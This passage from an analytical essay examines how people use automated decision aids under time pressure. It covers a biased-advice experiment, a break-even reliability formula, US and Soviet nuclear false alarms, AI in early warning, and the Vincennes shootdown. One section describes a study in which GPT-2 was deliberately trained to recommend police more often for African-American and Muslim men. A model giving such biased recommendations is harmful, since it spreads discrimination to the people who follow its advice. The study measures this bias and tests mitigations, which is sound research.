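Rieger and Manzey (2020) used tighter time limits in a simulated luggage check. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and they worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the aid's advice came first, the shorter limit made decisions worse whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit hurt only those working alone. Rushing people did not improve their results in either experiment by making them follow a good aid more closely. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

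Even a generous deadline can make people rush more than they need to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The advice was right for half the reviews, and people are barely better than chance at this task without help. In one condition, workers earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They averaged about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when there was no limit, and their accuracy fell slightly.

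Haduong and Smith conclude that these workers relied more on the AI, and one worker wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But in their measurements, workers whose AI came with explanations followed wrong advice more often under time pressure and used right advice less often to correct their own mistakes. That looks more like a failure to tell good advice from bad than a general rise in reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Time pressure seems to make people worse at judging advice, and it often, but not always, makes them follow more of it.

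When Haduong and Smith took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, workers spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Higher stakes may make people more careful without helping them spot the machine's mistakes.

### Advice from a biased model

A recommendation can also spread a prejudice that the person receiving it does not share. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary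 described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no AI advice, and the others received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat the groups equally. Some participants who received advice saw a recommendation, such as "you should call for police help", while others saw only an assessment, a flag indicating that the model had detected a risk of violence.

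Participants without advice showed no measurable bias. Clinicians who received recommendations from the biased model had 54% higher odds of calling the police for an African-American man than for a white man, and 49% higher odds if the man was Muslim. For non-experts the figures were 55% and 72%. Medical training made little difference to how people responded to the biased recommendations. Neither group showed a significant difference when the same model gave flags instead of recommendations.

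Adam and colleagues' task was about emergencies, but they set no time limit and excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. Their results therefore can't show whether flags would still protect people who had only seconds to decide.

The flags may also have been harmless partly because people ignored them. Even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect on non-experts. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's, as a designer would want, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ. The study measured bias, not whether each decision was correct, so it can't show how much useful advice people lost by ignoring the flags. In an interview with Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam said that presenting the advice differently could limit the harm but would not necessarily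 eliminate it.

### The break-even reliability

The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to. Recommendations tend to help when the aid is right and hurt when it is wrong, so whether they work better than evidence displays depends partly on how often the aid is right. A short calculation gives the accuracy above which they do.

Let r be the aid's reliability, the proportion of cases in which it is right. With a recommendation, people decide correctly in a proportion R1 of cases when the aid is right and R0 when it is wrong. With an evidence display they decide correctly in proportions E1 and E0 of the same two sets of cases. Their overall accuracy is then:

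with a recommendation: r × R1 + (1 − r) × R0

with an evidence display: r × E1 + (1 − r) × E0

If recommendations help when right and hurt when wrong, comparing the two gives the break-even point:

recommend if r > (E0 − R0) / [(E0 − R0) + (R1 − E1)]

E0 − R0 is the accuracy lost when a wrong recommendation replaces an evidence display, and R1 − E1 is the accuracy gained when a correct one does. Suppose people are right 95% of the time with a correct recommendation and 30% of the time with a wrong one, and that with an evidence display they are right 85% and 60% of the time in the same cases. A wrong recommendation then lowers accuracy by 30 points and a correct one raises it by 10, so the break-even reliability is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

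| Reliability of the aid | Accuracy with evidence display | Accuracy with recommendation | Accuracy of the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. In air defence, an aid might err mainly by mistaking airliners for attackers, and those errors could be far worse than the ones it prevents. If errors made when the aid is wrong do 100 times as much harm, E0 − R0 has to be multiplied by 100, and the break-even reliability rises to 30/30.1, or about 99.7%. At 99% reliability, recommending would prevent 99 ordinary errors in 1,000 decisions but cause three extra, more harmful ones, which together would do as much harm as 300 ordinary errors.

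Skitka's results allow the same calculation with real numbers. Her aid was right about 88 events in 100, and on those it raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. On the other 12, students with the aid were right 47% of the time, while by her totals students without it were right nearly 99% of the time. The aid needed to be right about 80% of the time to break even, so it was worth having, as the overall scores also show. Her scoring probably favours the group with instruments alone, since students who received no instructions could not follow a wrong one. Even so, the margin was thin, and students would have been better off with only the instruments if the errors the aid caused had been about twice as harmful as those it prevented.

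Time pressure also changes the break-even reliability. People with no time to read the evidence may do no better than chance when choosing between two options. If they also follow every recommendation, the formula gives a break-even reliability of 50%, so any aid that is right more than half the time is worth following. This assumes they would otherwise choose at random. An officer with no time to read the evidence can often fall back on a safe default, such as holding fire, and a recommendation is then worth following only if it does better than that default.

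### What changes as the aid improves

More reliable AI strengthens the case for recommendations because it is more likely to be above the break-even point. Raising reliability from 70% to 90% would be enough in the example where the errors are equally harmful, but raising it from 90% to 99% would not be enough where a rare error is 100 times as harmful.

The break-even reliability may also rise as the aid improves. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen an aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. An aid that almost never fails gives users little practice at catching its errors. If users' accuracy when the recommendation is wrong fell from 30% to 5% in the example, the break-even reliability would rise from 75% to about 85%. But a better AI's remaining mistakes may come from cases where the evidence itself is misleading. People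 working from the evidence would then make the same mistakes, so withholding the recommendation would help little.

Designers also need to know the reliability of each kind of recommendation, because overall reliability can be misleading. The satellite in the previous section was right on 99.99% of days, but only about 1% of its attack reports were true. An aid that recommended a launch after each report would have an excellent overall record, but almost all of its launch recommendations would be wrong. Recommendations to launch might therefore fail a reliability test that recommendations not to launch pass easily.

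The table also implies that above about 86% reliability, the aid alone is more accurate than a person who receives its recommendations, because people reject some good advice. Average accuracy is then no longer a reason to keep a person in the decision. But the person still overrules 30% of the wrong recommendations, which can matter far more than the lost accuracy if the aid's errors do great harm.

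### Students, professionals and simulated stakes

Many of these participants were students or online workers. Gegoff and colleagues warn that novices differ from experts in skill and motivation, and that real operations are more complex than their task. Haduong and Smith expect experts to seek information differently and to cope better with stress. The pathologists with more years of experience did rely less on the AI. But wrong advice still misled professional pilots, and biased recommendations still swayed clinicians.

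The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars, course credit or a stall in a simulator, and even the simulated nuclear crisis discussed later under escalation put no one in danger. Real danger might make people check advice more carefully, or it might leave them too frightened to check it at all, and we can't tell which from experiments that pay people for correct answers.

Experimenters also need enough wrong advice to measure its effects, so their aids failed often. The icing aid was wrong 30% of the time, and Skitka's failed on 12 events in about an hour. Participants usually knew the aids would make mistakes. An officer with a system that fails once in several years would have much less reason to expect a failure, and might catch fewer wrong recommendations than the students did.

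## Reporting an assessment up a chain: nuclear early warning

In the experiments, one person took advice from one machine, but a missile warning passes through several command centres before it can reach a president, and officers at each one judge it and pass it on. In the American system of the late 1970s, these officers received assessments of whether an attack was under way, and others chose the response. The system raised several serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the declassified records are detailed enough to compare what the screens showed with what people did.

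### The American conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the fullest public description of the system. Satellites first detected the heat of the rocket motor, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. The military calls this "dual phenomenology" because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. A heat source on the ground may resemble a rocket launch in satellite data, but it won't produce a radar track of an incoming missile. According to a 1980s account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, no significant action followed a satellite report until a second type of sensor confirmed it, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

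Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers outside NORAD could check its analysis against the sensor data.

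Whenever the data was ambiguous or threatening, the posts held a telephone conference. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | How often it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the four posts | Decide whether a detection was a threat | 1,622 times in 1979, 78 of them for possible threats to North America |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Work out the nature of the threat and take first steps to protect forces | Four times in 1979 and 1980, by the senators' count |
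| Missile Attack Conference | The president and all senior officials | Respond to an attack | Never, as of October 1980 |

NORAD's main contribution to these calls was a statement of confidence, such as "no", "medium" or "high". This was an assessment, but it could automatically escalate the call. Under the 1977 rules, if NORAD stated medium or high confidence during a Threat Assessment Conference, the call immediately became a Missile Attack Conference and the president joined it.

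When NORAD reported high confidence, it wasn't always clear what it was confident about. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Confidence in the equipment was justified, because it was tracking a real object, but that was no reason to believe an attack was under way.

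The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but only with data too uncertain for a confident decision. *Daily Report Item*, another note by Odom, described a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference caused by a computer error in a different radar system. That radar was one of the last sensors an incoming missile would reach, so a report from it alone looked doubtful from the start. In both cases the officers learned more from the sensors that detected nothing than from the one that raised the alarm.

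Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. Nobody they questioned disagreed, although there had been little formal study of the question. The two jobs involve different considerations, and both would be done in a time of "incredible tension and pressure". An officer who has to propose a response may start to interpret the evidence to fit that response. NORAD would therefore tell the president whether missiles were coming, and deciding what to do about them would begin only in the highest conference.

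Assessment and action were less clearly separated lower in the chain. On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and early tracking could not rule out that one would land in Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the conference opened. When it opened, the president's emergency airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, was already rolling. Five minutes later, the officers established that the missiles would land in the Soviet Far East. Forces had begun to move before the officers finished the assessment because aircraft on the ground have only a few minutes to escape.

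### 9 November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The warning looked realistic because somebody had written it to test the system, and NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false.

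Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs inconsistent with a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the airborne command post left without the president or the defense secretary.

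The records disagree about several parts of this story:

- **How long it lasted.** The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* has the test data on the live system for three minutes and NORAD's formal assessment after eight, compared with Brown's six. The figures may mark different moments, since the conference could have reached its conclusion before NORAD stated its confidence.
- **What nuclear forces did.** Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile and bomber crews did. Brown was writing within days and had access to the commands, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.
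- **What caused it.** The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software under test on NORAD's computers somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request was refused for lack of money.

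A famous phone call may have happened on a different night. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to call back with confirmation and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

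PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., which does not fit a call in the middle of the night. The alarm of 3 June 1980 started at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and its missile counts also jumped into the thousands. Gates may therefore have combined the two alarms.

Whatever its date, the story bears on whether withholding recommendations keeps people open-minded. Nobody had advised Brzezinski to retaliate, but according to Gates, hearing over the telephone how many missiles had been reported convinced him that the United States had to hit back. He didn't act on that conviction because he had decided to wait for confirmation.

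### 3 and 6 June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a computer chip that cost 46 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the backup centre's showed 9,000, and nobody had time to react.

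The next failure lasted about half an hour. The table combines the senators' account with two military records: the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), in which Brown reported to Carter, and Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon 200. NORAD: none | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
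| Less than 2 | SAC: the missiles soon disappeared again | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the early-warning radars | Crews stayed in their aircraft |
| 12 to 14 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed | The Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference |
| About 26 | Sensors still showed no missiles | The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, and Pacific Command started to launch its airborne command post |
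| 32 | No attack | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

The chip sat between NORAD's computers and the outgoing lines, so NORAD's own display never showed a false missile, and its officers couldn't see what they were sending to everyone else. They could truthfully report that all was clear while SAC's screen filled with missiles that NORAD seemed to be reporting.

Having two kinds of sensor could not prevent such a fault, because it arose after the sensors' data had been combined. The direct feed from the sensors exposed the fault. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different things. An officer who had seen only NORAD's summary could have noticed only the problem with how the numbers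 developed.

SAC started engines before it had an assessment because its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Brown told Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data was ambiguous. The standing orders therefore turned a report of evidence into an instruction. Hart and Goldwater called starting the engines prudent because it protects the bombers and is easily reversed.

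According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident by letting everyone hear that there was no threat. But convening the conference automatically set off protective measures in the Pacific, and as a result the airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Brown described the conference more conventionally, as a step up to get NORAD's assessment. During the same call, according to Budura, the Atlantic commander wrongly reported that he also had indications of missiles.

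On 6 June the chip failed again while NORAD was running its system in the same configuration to find the fault. SAC's displays showed about 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

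The documents disagree on even the basic facts of that afternoon. Hart and Goldwater put the start at 3:38 p.m., while Budura's clock times put it at 3:49. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a Threat Assessment Conference for that day. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the alarm never reached that level. Brown and the senators agree with the White House, so the auditors are probably wrong.

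The repairs gave NORAD a display of its own outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent a missile count. Routine messages no longer looked like attack warnings with zeros in them. SAC also adopted a rule that it would not put its forces on alert until NORAD stated medium or high confidence, or until the sensors' direct data showed an attack.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's error. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the same false alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same moment. His concern has some merit. Random 2s made a crude imitation of an attack, and every sensor contradicted them, so the incidents are weak evidence of how officers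 would treat a plausible false alarm with some sensor data behind it.

Officials also worried about failing to respond to a real attack. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it, but did not find an answer.

### September 1983: the alarm and the officer

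The best-known Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it mainly from interviews and memoirs, because almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available. The satellite warning system had entered service nine months earlier. A computer processed the satellites' signals, and operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

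That night the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army, and apparently up the whole chain to the General Staff. The crew checked their equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But they could not see the missiles in the picture, and the officer in charge, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

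Petrov later explained that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

The computer supplied an assessment, and Petrov replaced it with his own. He had evidence that the computer's conclusion left out, and he used knowledge of politics and strategy that the computer did not have. His distrust of the machine also helped.

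Podvig thinks the familiar account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger, because the Soviet procedure had several more steps. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff believed an alarm, its duty officer would set up a call between the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then issue a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack. The 1983 alarm was therefore unlikely to lead to anything graver than a preliminary command. Podvig also finds no sign that higher command centres were ready to believe the alarm, and thinks they would probably have rejected it even without Petrov.

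The argument from procedure is persuasive, but the one from lack of evidence is weaker, since Podvig himself describes the record as fragmentary. A preliminary command would also have carried risk, because it would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if its officers detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. That is a lot of authority to grant because of a software error, even if several more things had to fail before anyone could use it.

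In an earlier Soviet incident, in the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to all of the roughly thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one division obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Podvig attributes much of the safety of the Soviet system to this sort of scepticism, which operators had because they knew their equipment was unreliable.

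It was lucky that the order was false. If twenty-nine of the thirty centres would also have questioned a genuine order, the Soviet Union had another serious problem, because it could not count on its orders being followed. We can't tell whether they would have, because the incident shows only how they treated a mistaken one. It does suggest that people's willingness to follow an instruction depends on how much they trust the system that issued it.

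### Launch on warning and deferred response

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Under a deferred response, it waits for better confirmation. The Soviet Union chose to wait in the 1970s. Podvig explains that the Soviets had no radars abroad that could detect incoming missiles early, so launching on warning would have been extremely risky. They also expected enough of their forces to survive an attack to strike back. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

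Waiting reveals whether there are explosions, which a faulty chip or a test program can't produce. In the earlier calculation, reports from a satellite and a radar left a 9% chance that there was no attack. If the predicted time of impact then passes without explosions, it is nearly certain that there was no attack. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, and the simulated Chinese attack was reported to the General Staff as real. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, but if it had been slower, the absence of explosions would have shown that the alarm was false.

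The form of the machine's advice matters less to leaders who plan to wait for explosions before retaliating than to leaders who plan to launch on warning. If an advisor wrongly recommends retaliation five minutes after the first signal, leaders who plan to wait can accept its reasoning completely and still have about twenty more minutes to learn that it was wrong. Leaders who plan to launch on warning have to decide before the missiles arrive, when later evidence would come too late to correct a mistake. For them it matters a great deal whether the screen reads "attack likely" or "launch now", and whether they can see the sensor data for themselves.

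The incident of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes, from the first false display to the end of the last conference. A missile from Soviet territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The officers knew long before the end that the alarm was false, but a policy of launching before impact would have required an answer while the conferences were still under way.

Both superpowers moved towards faster responses around that time. According to the National Security Archive, an option to launch under attack became part of American war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, the command expert quoted earlier, believed that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch during an attack, though it still planned to wait for the first explosions.

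In its published 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia goes further and reserves the right to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to the mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he expects that the basic procedure is still the Soviet one.

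Deferring a response is also risky, because the leaders who would give the order may die in the first strike. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a system of command rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation, although many accounts describe Perimeter as an automatic "dead hand". Podvig cites Soviet documents in which officials discussed an automatic mode, but the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way.

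### AI in the warning chain

Governments publish little about their use of AI in nuclear warning. Several have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but an AI could still shape the assessment those people rely on. In his 2026 analysis of the American warning rules, Hayes expects AI support systems to play a growing role in early warning. He compares them to the "walkers" in the 2011 rulebook, who were probably staff that moved between consoles looking for anomalies and contradictions. An AI could be useful in this modest role. On 3 June 1980, an AI that could see every post's screen could have pointed out at once that SAC's display showed missiles and NORAD's showed none.

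Under the same rules, operators of the system that warns regional commanders must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war. If an AI prepared the report, the second press might be the only moment when a person had to stop and look at it.

The main argument for using AI in nuclear early warning is that it would give leaders more time to decide. It could compare thousands of signals in seconds and bring the president into the conference sooner. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) reply that people would use up the time saved checking the AI's output.

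Whether an AI saves officers time depends on how long they spend checking its answer. Suppose officers need three minutes to compare the sensor reports, and an AI does it in ten seconds. If they accept its answer unchecked, they save 2 minutes 50 seconds. If they spend two minutes checking it, they save 50 seconds. If they repeat the whole comparison, they lose ten seconds. Officers can save the full amount only by giving up their independent judgment, the safeguard that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

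The historical record also supports the reply because the step that an AI could speed up was already short. In November 1979, officers spotted the contradictions within a minute. On 3 June 1980, SAC learned from NORAD almost immediately that there was no sign of a launch. The rest of the half hour went to finding the source of the false data and getting everyone to agree that it was false. In a real attack, software also couldn't remove the physical part of the delay, because a radar can't confirm a missile until the missile comes into its view.

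A faster assessment also doesn't help much if the delay is at the top of the chain. President Carter's deputy national security adviser later told the National Security Archive that when Carter took part in a drill for a Missile Attack Conference, he found more than 20 people on the line and did not know who most of them were. Including fewer people in the call might have saved as much time as a better computer.

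The reply is less convincing when officers can easily check the output. An AI that displayed "attack 92% likely" would force them either to trust it or to redo its work. One that displayed "NORAD reports 200 missiles, satellites report none, radars report none" would point them to three screens they could read in a few seconds. NORAD's repairs in 1980 included simple programs that checked each outgoing message against its input data. These programs saved time without requiring anyone to accept a new judgment about Soviet intentions.

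AI might also save crews time outside a crisis. In the first half of 1980 the four command posts held 2,228 Missile Display Conferences, about 12 a day, and only 69 of them concerned possible threats to North America. Software that handled the routine ones could leave crews less tired and more attentive when a serious one came. But the software might one day classify a real launch as routine, and crews would have less practice at telling the two apart.

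Leaders would also have to use the extra minutes for waiting. If an AI delivers a sound assessment three minutes earlier, the president could spend those minutes waiting for data from a second sensor. But staff could equally start the conference and expect a decision three minutes earlier, before the radar that might have contradicted the satellite could detect anything.

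## Displaying tracks and proposing engagements: the Vincennes and Patriot

An air-defence crew may have only a minute or two to decide and nobody to consult, whereas officers watching for nuclear missiles could check their screens against those of other command posts. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Vincennes's radar system held accurate data that the crew misreported, while Patriot's computers produced false threats and the crews acted on them. On these facts alone, the first case would support having machines recommend action and the second would count against it.

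### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The fullest source on the Vincennes is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his superiors General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own views. The ship's Aegis computers had recorded the radar's measurements and much of what the operators did at their consoles, so the investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The recordings did not cover the consoles of the captain and his main air-defence adviser.

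On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain and his team worked. During this fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

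| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported and did |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | First radar contact, with an identification code of the type airliners use | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 34 | 6,160 feet and climbing, same code | The identification supervisor announced a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 28 to 29 | 7,000 feet | The captain told his headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer called out that it might be an airliner |
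| 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | The altitude reports reaching the captain were still correct |
| 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | An operator was reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The ship launched two missiles. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet |
| 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

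The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read an aircraft's code on his separate display, the supervisor had to point the ship's query at a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so he was still querying the airport after the airliner had left. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had answered, and that the weather had helped by carrying radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis system, which matched each code to a track, never held a military code for Flight 655, so in this case the computer's processed data was right and the rawer evidence misled the crew.

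The false altitude is harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which the operator was sure that he was watching an attacking fighter and his mind rejected data that did not fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the operator had read out distances, which really were falling, and listeners took them for altitudes. Three other crew members supported the operator's account, though it is unclear whether they reached it independently. Some of what they remembered certainly happened later. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

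Other evidence against the airliner was also weak. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Silence was therefore nearly as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. The captain was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but a large screen in the combat information centre showed it as a single line.

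### The captain already had a recommendation

Captain Will Rogers made his decision with the help of a human advisor rather than from a display of evidence. His own screen was set to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat, and he followed the aircraft mostly by listening. He had placed his most trusted air-defence officer beside him to summarise the air picture and recommend what to do.

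This arrangement worked at first. The adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, and Rogers refused because the ship had not detected the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. But in the last minute and 40 seconds, the adviser told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. According to Crist, the adviser could have seen the true altitude on the readout in front of him. The adviser told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had to make a "split second recommendation". Crist added that moving the adviser next to Rogers had left a less experienced officer in the adviser's usual post, which removed a second check on the reports.

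Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide, and the gunboats took up most of that time. Crist put the real decision time at less than a minute. Fogarty's team found that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and the decision. That was enough time for somebody to glance at a readout, but not to question the operator or start again from the data.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft and assessed it correctly. Two of the ship's operators recalled identifying it as a regular airliner flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and no radar emissions, decided it was no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for the ship. Still, the case shows that officers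 could reach the right answer from the evidence in the time available.

Later critics disputed how much of the pressure was unavoidable. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, publicly accused the Vincennes of being too aggressive. A 1992 thesis on the shootdown, available from the online archive The Black Vault, criticised earlier research for concentrating on stress and looked instead at the organisation and its circumstances. If Carlson was right, keeping the ship away from the gunboats would have left her captain more attention for the aircraft, whatever his screens showed.

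### Would a machine's recommendation have helped?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Crist thought the last false report, that the aircraft was descending rapidly, may have been pivotal. Crowe, however, doubted that the correct altitude would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack.

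The disagreement is about how strongly a change in altitude distinguishes an attacker from an airliner. Suppose the other evidence made an attack 50% likely. If descending is five times as probable for an attacker as for an airliner, the false report raised the probability to 83%. If climbing is five times as probable for an airliner, the true reading would have lowered it to 17%. The mistake would then have changed the decision of any captain whose threshold for acting lay between those figures. Crowe in effect held that altitude was much weaker evidence than this. If both ratios were 1.2, the probabilities would be 55% and 45%, and the error would seldom matter. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft meant no harm, which supports Crist. But Fogarty was thinking mainly of aircraft above 25,000 feet, and Flight 655 was much lower.

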